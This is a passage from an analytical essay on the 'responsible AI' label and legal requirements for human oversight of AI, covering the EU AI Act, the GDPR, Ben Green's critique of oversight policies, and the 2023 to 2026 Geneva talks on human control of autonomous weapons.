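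Nobody knows how often the labels have these effects. In some experiments, people treat humanlike robots much as they treat other people, and even accept their apologies. In others, they cooperate less with a machine than with a stranger. The participants were dealing with robots and programs, so their reactions may be weak evidence of how two words in a policy's title affect readers. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of readers the same account of a wrong flag, calling the model "responsible AI" for one group and "AI made responsibly" for the other, and asking both groups whom they blame. Reviews of usage can show that authors use a term loosely, but not that anyone is worse off as a result.

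### In defence of the labels

Defenders of the labels can reply that the adjectives are shorthand, just as a "responsible budget" is one that responsible people drew up. Vassilakopoulou, Parmiggiani and colleagues, in *Responsible AI*, define the term as the practice of developing, using and governing AI in a human-centred way, so the term describes something people do. According to *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), the computer scientist Virginia Dignum likewise sees responsibility as mainly about developers and organisations taking responsibility for their systems. The same paper cites Michael Winikoff's view that people need a social framework for recourse before they can come to trust an autonomous system; engineers cannot provide that framework by changing the software.

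Other definitions are less careful about separating people from systems. Göllner and colleagues require decision-making "with good intentions", which is an odd requirement for an automated decision. Even Dignum describes accountability as a system explaining and justifying its decisions to the people it interacts with. Of her three principles, she seems to assign responsibility to people and accountability to the machine.

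Reyes-Cruz and colleagues suggest expressions such as "AI made responsibly" instead. The change would take almost no effort and would make it clearer that the responsibility belongs to people, but "responsible" could still have any of its five senses. Other critics would describe software only with words that suit software, such as "reliable", "safe" and "explainable". This would avoid suggesting that software has agency, but a label like "reliable AI" does not obviously cover the caseworker or a claimant's right to appeal, because neither is a property of the model. These critics do want to cover such things, and propose that people speak of being responsible *about* AI.

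The labels can also be defended on political grounds, because people who disagree about the details can still share a budget and a department under a broad name. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues add that principles may be broad on purpose, because many ethical questions have no definitive answer. Broad categories can also be useful in research. Deng and colleagues put all their topics under one heading partly to find obstacles common to different kinds of work, and partly to avoid overlooking any topic. If the label attracted resources, that could explain the growth they describe in professional work on responsible AI, but public scandals or the prospect of regulation might explain it equally well.

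This defence is partly reasonable, but a department with a broad name still has to divide its money. A responsible-AI unit at the council could spend its whole budget on privacy and explanation, which appear in most of the definitions, and truthfully report progress while the caseworker still had no time to read the files. To prevent this, the council could keep the unit's name and write down the caseworker's task separately, including which errors she should catch, which decisions she has to make herself, and how anyone would notice if she were failing.

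## What laws and standards require

The council could model a written description of the caseworker's task on official texts. Many of them call for human oversight, but under different headings and for different purposes. The EU's AI Act describes it in the most detail, although its oversight rules do not apply yet.

### Where five official texts put oversight

In 2019, the European Commission's expert group put human agency and oversight first among its seven requirements. The other six cover a system's safety and robustness, its handling of privacy and data, its transparency, its fairness (including diversity and non-discrimination), its effects on society and the environment, and accountability for it. The group wanted oversight to keep AI from undermining human autonomy or causing other harm. Kowald and colleagues, who draw on the group's guidelines, use "agency" for people's control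 over important parts of their own lives and treat oversight as one way to support it, though they note that some writers treat the two terms as synonyms. In the benefits office, the caseworker provides oversight to support the claimant's agency.

The voluntary risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* presents these characteristics alongside the European definition. The NIST framework covers human oversight separately, among the tasks of organisations that manage AI risks. These organisations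 should specify who has which role in overseeing their systems, and should define, assess and document the oversight process.

NIST may have left oversight off the list because a characteristic belongs to a system and oversight is something people do. But people also have to provide accountability, which is on the list. The omission matters if a buyer asks a vendor only about the seven characteristics, because the vendor could answer for all of them without mentioning who checks the flags. The transatlantic document partly fills this gap by extending trustworthiness to every process and actor in a system's life cycle, though it doesn't try to harmonise the two lists completely.

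The OECD's 2019 AI principles asked for safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". The May 2024 revision asks for a capacity for human agency and oversight, including to deal with misuse, under a principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. A separate principle on safety now calls for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, but does not use the word "oversight".

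The table adds two EU laws, the AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

| Text | Oversight | Explanation | Fairness | Accountability | What oversight is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | First requirement, with human agency | Part of transparency | A requirement, with diversity and non-discrimination | A requirement | Keeping AI from undermining autonomy or causing other harm |
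| NIST framework, 2023 | Among an organisation's tasks | A characteristic, with interpretability | A characteristic | A characteristic, with transparency | Managing risk in general |
| OECD principles, 2024 | A safeguard for human rights and democratic values | A principle, with transparency | Same principle as oversight | A principle | Protecting those values, including against misuse |
| GDPR | Right to human intervention, Article 22 | Articles 13 to 15 | A basic principle, Article 5 | Article 5 | Protecting the rights and interests of the person affected |
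| AI Act | Articles 14 and 26 | Articles 13 and 86 | No article of its own | No article of its own | Preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |

Only the two laws create legal duties. The AI Act also states its aim for oversight narrowly enough that someone could in principle check whether an overseer achieves it.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act and was published in July 2026, describes the Act's aims as improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy AI" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's definitions don't include "trustworthy", which describes the purpose of the whole law. The duties are set out in separate articles, most of which concern high-risk systems. An inspector could penalise the council for failing to assign a trained overseer,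 but not merely for using an untrustworthy model.

If the office were in the EU, its model would very probably count as high-risk, because Annex III of the AI Act includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. Article 14 would then govern human oversight of the model.

Under the first paragraph, providers (the firms that put a system on the market) must design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly where such risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. The caseworker is therefore there to catch remaining risks, and her presence does not excuse the vendor for supplying an inaccurate model.

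Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) observe in *Better together?* that Article 14 doesn't give human autonomy as an aim of oversight, although the expert group's 2019 guidelines made it the main one. A recital in the Act's preamble still repeats what the guidelines say about autonomy and dignity, but recitals create no duties. The article itself therefore offers little support for the view that oversight should give claimants influence over decisions.

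The third paragraph requires measures proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and its context of use. The provider may build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For example, a vendor might build in a screen that shows the evidence before the flag, and instruct the council to have a second official review a sample of cases.

The fourth paragraph describes what the assigned people must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

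- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to detect and address anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, for instance with a stop button.

Most of these abilities correspond to knowledge and causal power, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Awareness of automation bias may help with self-control, another condition, but a tired caseworker can know about the bias and still give in to it. Nothing in the paragraph corresponds to the condition of fitting intentions, so a caseworker could have all five abilities but little reason to use them.

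The stop button also needs more thought in an office than in a factory. If stopping the model also stops every payment waiting for its output, families lose money. Somebody has to decide beforehand that the safe state is one where payments continue.

Only the fifth paragraph of Article 14 requires a human in the loop to confirm individual outputs. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses where EU or national law deems it disproportionate. Under the rest of the article, a benefits office could stop payments automatically with a caseworker supervising on the loop, provided that this reduced the risks enough. A rule that only a person may stop the payments would have to come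 from another law.

### Duties of the organisation that uses the system

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" can reasonably include time, which people need in order to use even a well-designed screen. However, the article does not set a maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

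The same article would also require the council to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the model and keep its logs for at least six months. If the council had reason to think the model posed a serious enough risk even when used as instructed, it would have to inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend the model's use. It would also have to tell claimants that they were subject to a high-risk system. Together, these duties come closer than Article 14 does to the systemic oversight that one caseworker cannot provide.

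Corrêa and colleagues divide the overseers into providers, deployers, and the people whom deployers appoint, and criticise how work is split among these groups. The provider decides most of the technical measures but may know little about where the system will operate, and the Act does not expressly oblige provider and deployer to design oversight together before the system is first used. A vendor might test its model on city claimants and never learn that many of the council's claimants are seasonal farm workers. The appointed overseer then has to compensate for a design she could not influence. Under Article 26 and the Act's rules on monitoring after sale, the vendor does get information back, but only once the model has started flagging people.

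The Act gives these overseers little guidance on fairness. Corrêa and colleagues count five mentions of the word in its 144 pages and find no definition in the binding part. They still connect oversight with fairness, partly because discrimination violates a fundamental right and partly because an overseer is someone the law can hold liable. They also point to empathy, using the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student has been caring for siblings and adjusts the assessment. Software applying a fixed standard would not do this. Similarly, a caseworker might learn that a claimant's income became irregular because he was in hospital. Article 14 permits this kind of attention but does not require the caseworker to speak to the claimant.

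Under the 2026 amendment, providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy, but must take measures to support its development. The stricter duty to appoint competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems remains. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could rely on the Act to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The amendment also allows deployers to do so in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. The council could therefore have an analyst compare wrong flags across ethnic groups.

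### Explanations for the office and for the claimant

The Act has two articles on explanation, each for a different audience. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may fail and the oversight measures. When appropriate, they must also give its performance for specific groups. They must include technical means of explaining an output only "where applicable", so the article doesn't oblige every vendor to explain every output.

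Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer makes using the output of a high-risk AI system. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If that person asks, the deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure.

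The vendor could satisfy Article 13 in full while the council breached Article 86. Suppose the vendor tells the council that its model wrongly flags one honest claim in fifty, and more among people with irregular incomes. The council can use this to decide how carefully staff should check such claims, but a claimant could not learn from it that his own payment stopped because of two large deposits without payslips.

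BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that the second kind of explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) similarly notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. But Article 86 gives a right only to the explanation, not to a new decision or a hearing before a different official, and it sets no deadline for a reply. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, which is one reason an AlgoSoc commentary doubts that it will have much practical effect alongside the GDPR.

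### Postponed rules and unfinished standards

Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, which include those for public benefits. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

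Public bodies may have longer to comply. The amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. If the council's vendor doesn't significantly change the model's design, the caseworker might not have the protection of Article 26 until then.

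On its face, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has existed since 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter and Article 86 is in the ninth chapter. However, a claimant who demanded an explanation today would probably meet two objections. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, and Article 111 seems to exempt the operators of existing systems from the whole Act for now.

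Lawmakers partly blamed late standards for the difficulty of complying on time. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard (one that the EU has recognised in its *Official Journal*) is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight, but they did not finish it before the original deadline. ISO, the international standards body, has also been working on guidelines for human oversight (42105), and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a *Human oversight guideline*. Neither by itself gives a provider the presumption of compliance.

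The difficulty of testing oversight may help explain the delay. An auditor can check that a stop button works, that the caseworker attended a course and that her dismissals release payments. But according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise their own automation bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough. If a standard covered only what is easy to inspect, an office could meet it even though the caseworker caught hardly any mistakes. One remedy would be to add claims with known errors to her queue and require her to find a certain share of them, but someone would have to choose that share, and staff might object to the tests.

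### "Meaningful" in data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people, including claimants, a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation that relies on the exception for contracts or the one for explicit consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

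Because of the word "solely", an organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm". The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines. Under their test, quoted by Corrêa and colleagues, oversight is meaningful, rather than a "token gesture", if the person has "the authority and competence to change the decision". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. Oversight by a caseworker who is not allowed to dismiss flags, or who never opens the file, therefore fails the test.

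The EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank or other third party draws strongly on the score. Corrêa and colleagues take the judgment to mean that human involvement must be significant and able to influence the outcome. A claimant whose caseworker confirms nearly every flag could similarly argue that the model had in effect decided. The caseworker's confirmation rate alone would not prove this, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate model would also confirm nearly everything. The office would need other evidence that she had examined the claims, such as notes of what she checked.

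Under the GDPR, a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside Article 22, so the special rights attached to solely automated decisions no longer apply. Under the AI Act, human oversight is an additional duty that leaves the others in place. An office that wanted to escape obligations would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the caseworker's role under the GDPR, but would gain much less by doing so under the AI Act.

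The word "meaningful" also appears in Article 15, which lets anyone subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case concerning Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

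The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If disclosure might reveal a trade secret, the company must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The ruling helps claimants, but the right it interprets applies to automated decisions, so a genuine review by the caseworker could weaken a claimant's case for using it. Article 86 of the AI Act is useful here because it covers decisions based on an AI system's output even when a person makes them.

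Britain has since departed from the EU's rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 in British law and defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The general restriction now covers only decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant automated decisions, organisations must inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

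Under data protection law, a British council could therefore have more freedom to let software stop payments and offer a human review afterwards. It would have less freedom if the model used claimants' medical details, as benefits systems often do. A review that starts only after a complaint would help only the families who complain.

Under all these rules, meaningful involvement depends mostly on one person's authority, competence and attention. The philosophers' meaningful human control also requires the system itself to respond to the right reasons. The caseworker could therefore satisfy the data protection authorities while using a model that tracked house moves instead of fraud.

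### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Ben Green, an American scholar of public policy, thinks many of these rules do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. The policies took three approaches: restricting fully automated decisions, requiring that staff keep their discretion, and requiring human input to be meaningful.

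Green cites evidence that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, because they cannot reliably judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes. He concludes that policies relying on them do not protect the public and create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial tools. Such policies also let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong, because a frontline employee was supposed to prevent it. Giving that employee an explanation may not help. Corrêa and colleagues, citing Green, note that explanations can increase people's trust in a system even when it is malfunctioning.

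Corrêa and colleagues agree that oversight is "not a panacea" and that even people with training, authority and time may be poor at finding errors. But they still call oversight crucial to AI governance, and think better research on how people respond to AI can improve it. Gaube and colleagues place oversight within a larger system of risk management because it cannot address every risk. On this view, a caseworker who catches only half of the wrong flags is still worth having if the vendor has tested the model, an analyst monitors its error rates and claimants can appeal.

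The two sides compare human review with different alternatives. Suppose the model wrongly flags 40 families a year and the caseworker clears half of those flags. If the council would have used the model anyway, she spares 20 families. But if the councillors would have rejected the model without her and kept an older method that wrongly flagged 12, the promise of human review has led to 20 wrong decisions instead of 12, even though she did her job as well as anyone could expect. Green's objection depends on the second case being common. His survey documents the promises of human review in the policies, but it cannot show how many agencies would have rejected a tool without them.

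His criticism is strongest against laws that let a human reviewer replace other protections. Under the GDPR, for example, a reviewer's involvement can take a decision outside Article 22. The criticism has less force against the AI Act, which requires accuracy, data quality and risk management whether or not anyone reviews the output. Even under the Act, though, a council could treat the vendor's compliance as a reason not to ask whether it should use a model to detect fraud at all.

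Green proposes to move the burden from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. This would be slow, and a small council might struggle to produce the evidence, although several councils using the same model could share the cost of a trial. Article 27 of the AI Act requires part of this. Before public bodies first use a high-risk system, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight, but they don't have to show that the people they appoint can catch the system's mistakes.

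## What states have negotiated on weapons

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that armed forces use only for military purposes. States have discussed human control of weapons separately, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty restricts arms such as booby traps and laser weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, which helps explain why they have spent years on the choice and order of a few words.

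### Judgement or control

Diplomats started from two phrases that appeared within months of each other. In November 2012, a US Department of Defense directive required autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2013, Article 36 published its demand for "meaningful human control."

Both phrases contain an adjective that somebody has to interpret, and in the directive's case the department itself does so. The nouns, judgement and control, also differ in meaning. A commander who studies the maps, consults a lawyer and then releases a weapon has exercised judgement, even if the weapon goes on to attack a convoy she never meant it to attack. She had control only if the weapon's actions depended on her decision.

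The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and in 2021 they failed to agree on any rules for autonomous weapons. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* blamed resistance from Russia, the United States and other countries. Members did reaffirm principles from 2019 under which people remain responsible at all times for the use of these weapons. The US delegation said it preferred a non-binding text that would clarify existing law and promote standards of responsible behaviour.

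### The draft text

In 2023, the CCW's members asked a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) to formulate elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over the next three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on.

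Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the November 2024 version of the rolling text would have prohibited the use of any lethal autonomous weapon that operated without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), did not include this prohibition, but stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. It still banned weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, and the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as those laws require.

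Under the December version, states should ensure judgement and control through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- a safeguard that stops the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning;
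- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to military objects.

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search an empty strip of desert for tanks. It can search for at most half an hour and attack at most three tanks, and it destroys itself when the time is up. If she has considered the law and the weapon cannot extend its own search, she could satisfy every item on the list without seeing any of the tanks before the weapon hits them. Nobody would be in the loop or on the loop. Wood defends this kind of control, which is set in advance, but it falls short of the control over individual attacks that Article 36 wanted.

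Other parts of the draft concern what people know about the weapon. Under the draft, states should test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and give them interfaces they can understand. They should also try to prevent automation bias and bias in data sets. Biased data could cause the software to misidentify civilians from one region as fighters more often than civilians from another.

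These measures were recommendations, since the draft used "should" where a treaty would normally use "shall". Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that some observers at an online consultation in January 2026 objected that legal reviews, testing and training ought to be obligations. The chair also explained why he had moved the phrase on human judgement and control from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move matters because states can refuse new duties but have already accepted the existing ones.

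### "Good faith human judgement and care"

The United States had made a similar point in 2025. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, reported in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that the US delegation called the phrase a new term that the laws of war do not require. The delegation said that states interpret "human control" and its variants differently, and argued that combining judgement and control "in a single package" would leave even more room for interpretation. It wanted the group to detail the core legal requirements and specific measures for meeting them.

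This is a reasonable objection to a vague phrase. Philosophers who have studied meaningful human control for years still disagree about whether a fully self-driving car can be under it. An officer can follow a half-hour limit more easily than an instruction to keep control, but she also needs to know what the limit is for. Otherwise she cannot judge whether half an hour is too long over a particular area.

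In March 2026, the United States refused to accept "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. This would have shifted attention from the weapon's behaviour to the conduct of the person using it. For example, an officer might honestly believe, after a proper briefing, that her weapon can tell a troop carrier from a school bus. If it can't, she has still acted in good faith and with care, but no one controls which of the two it attacks.

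Many delegations rejected the proposal as insufficient to protect civilians or uphold the law. Pakistan answered the more general complaint that existing treaties do not mention human control by saying that states should ask whether the safeguards meet the challenges of this century, not whether the words are already in the law. Over 40 states supported negotiations based on the draft when the March session began, and more than 70 did by the end of the week.

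Varella interprets the US position in light of a dispute a few weeks earlier. The AI company Anthropic prohibits the use of its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. The US defence department pressed the company to change its terms, and when it refused, the government designated it a "supply chain risk". Its competitor OpenAI then announced an agreement with the department. In the alleged wording that Varella quotes, OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The promise therefore applies only where one of those other texts requires human control. If they required only judgement and care, the department could argue that the promise never applied.

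### "Control and human judgment"

The expert group began its last session on 31 August 2026 with a draft whose paragraph 36 required human judgement and control. During the session, delegations debated the chair's suggestion to change the phrase to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch, in its statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged states to keep the measures listed in the paragraph and to link the word "human" to both nouns. In the chair's version, "human" clearly applies only to judgement, so a reader could suppose that software supplies the control.

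The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, shows why some states wanted the change. Israel thought that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, encouraged people to expect continuous human control while a weapon operates. Portugal held that control must be inherently human. Britain replied that human mechanisms are only part of what keeps a weapon lawful. For instance, a software boundary that a weapon cannot cross is a control even though no person is restraining the weapon.

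Panama denied that human control was a new or vague idea, and said states needed it to determine who would be legally responsible for a war crime. Canada and Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one. Greece's reason was that the rest of the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

If Greece was right, reversing the words made little difference. Bangladesh worried that a different part of the chair's text, which let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", could allow human involvement to become merely remote or procedural. Indirect control could be a strict limit that a commander sets just before an attack, or a signature on a purchase order years earlier.

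Singapore objected to a proposed amendment that would have required people to remain able to give effect to their judgement throughout a system's operation. It said this was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and no human could intervene meaningfully.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, took a position between these. It agreed with several states that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The commander in the desert might pass that test if she had good reason to expect only tanks there. She would probably fail it if she released the same weapon over a town, even with a live picture on her screen.

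The group adopted its report, with the phrase "control and human judgment", by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September. The chair presented the result the following week, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and an account of how people exercise them and of relevant measures.

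Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the same report a little differently. It says the report affirms the need for "human control and judgment", restoring the word order the organisation had asked for. It also says that the scope narrowed from all international law to the laws of war alone. The chair's description sounds wider, since several delegations hold that human rights law also applies in armed conflict. On the narrower reading, a state could comply with the text without considering whether an attack violated anyone's human rights.

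Some states joined the consensus on the understanding that it committed them to very little. Just before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that the phrase "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* calls the text non-binding and reports that the United States had sought flexibility on human judgement. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide its forms and methods.

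### The clause on explanation

States also disagreed about what people must be able to know about a weapon. At the January consultation, observers complained that the draft lacked the group's previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. That language was back in the draft by July. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) refers to a paragraph 39(c) that required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC regarded adequate predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful human control.

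In the September debate, also recorded in a United Nations transcript, Mexico supported the clause as a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability. Ukraine called the part on predictability and reliability common sense, because any responsible user wants to know how a weapon will behave. Other states, including the United Arab Emirates, asked how predictable a weapon had to be. Australia and Singapore proposed adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", which would make the requirement more realistic but let each army decide what is adequate.

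Britain objected in particular to "traceable". A reader might take it to mean that people can trace an attack back to an accountable decision-maker, which is roughly the philosophers' tracing condition. Engineers generally mean that they can reconstruct a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs. A weapon could be traceable in the engineers' sense even if no officer had ever understood what it would do. Britain suggested referring only to explainability, and specifying that the explanation should go to the people who make decisions about a system's development and use.

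On 3 September, the chair circulated a revised draft that kept the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability and added a clarification of what they required. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not accept them as agreed concepts in the laws of war or think that everyone understood them in the same way, but he kept them because many others attached great importance to the paragraph. The terms were removed within the next two days. Human Rights Watch reports their absence from the final version and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. According to the chair, the text still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

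How much this matters depends on which word is missing. Predictability protects people before an attack, because a commander who cannot intervene later has to rely on it when she decides whether to release the weapon. The duty to make the weapon's effects understandable probably gives much of the same protection. Traceability is harder to replace, because a state might understand in general what its weapon does and still keep no record that would let an investigator work out why it hit a bus. The state would remain responsible in principle, but nobody could easily show whether the operator, the developer or the commander had made the mistake.

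### Two more years

The group's report went to the review conference in November 2026. Seventy-six states now supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year. The Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, carried by WFTV, names seven countries that had proposed starting negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

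When the conference ended on Saturday 21 November, members had agreed to spend two more years on an instrument. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop". Other accounts give the verb as "elaborate". Anews reports that the expert group may make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

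Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia, but also the United States. The ICRC pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Unlike the CCW, that committee can pass resolutions by vote.

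Changing "negotiate" to "develop" allows a state to take part for two years without conceding that the result should bind it. The change does not lower any standard for weapons, because the conference set none.

### "Responsible" as a military frame

Outside the CCW, states have found it easier to agree on "responsible" military AI. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. iTnews' *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding "call to action". The signatories committed to using military AI in accordance with their legal obligations and without undermining international security, stability and accountability. Israel attended but did not sign.

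At the same summit, the United States presented the framework behind its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The framework repeated the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch challenged the US government to define "appropriate" and to negotiate binding law instead of working on political declarations.

Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher on military AI, argues that the "responsible AI" frame lets states be vague and may weaken efforts to agree on binding rules. Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law at Utrecht University, similarly objected that the summit's statement lets states develop military AI however they like "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'", and that nobody enforces it.

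The charge that "responsible" is vague is hard to dispute. The Geneva drafts at least state a purpose for human judgement and control, which is to keep a weapon's use and effects within the law, and they list measures that serve it. An inspector could ask whether the weapon in the desert had a time limit and a way to disable itself. An inspector would have nothing comparable to check for "responsible" use, because a government that signed the call to action might cite a legal review, an ethics course or an officer watching a screen, and any of these could count.

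It is less clear whether the responsible AI frame has weakened support for a treaty. Russia and the United States already resisted binding rules in 2021, two years before the first summit, and support for negotiations has grown since then. The Netherlands co-hosted the summit and provided the chair of the expert group, so at least one government saw no need to choose between the two. A voluntary declaration might still help governments that oppose a treaty, because they can cite it as evidence that they are already acting. Showing that it did would require evidence that some state would otherwise have agreed to binding rules.

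Defenders of the frame can reply that it covers far more than weapons. The draft text applies only to systems that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes software that recommends targets to an officer who then orders the strike, however quickly she approves the recommendations, and language models that summarise intelligence reports. Varella notes that the US military used Claude in its war on Iran during the dispute with Anthropic. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not have covered that use. Automation bias is probably a greater danger in these advisory systems than in a weapon that works alone, since they depend on a person checking the output.

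Another reply is that the frame brings in states that reject a treaty. The United States and China both signed in 2023, which supports this, and a modest promise from a major military power may do more good than a strict one from a country with no such weapons. But a signature is weak evidence that a state has changed its conduct. Three years later in Geneva, the United States still refused to accept "human control".

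### Whether the word changes a duty

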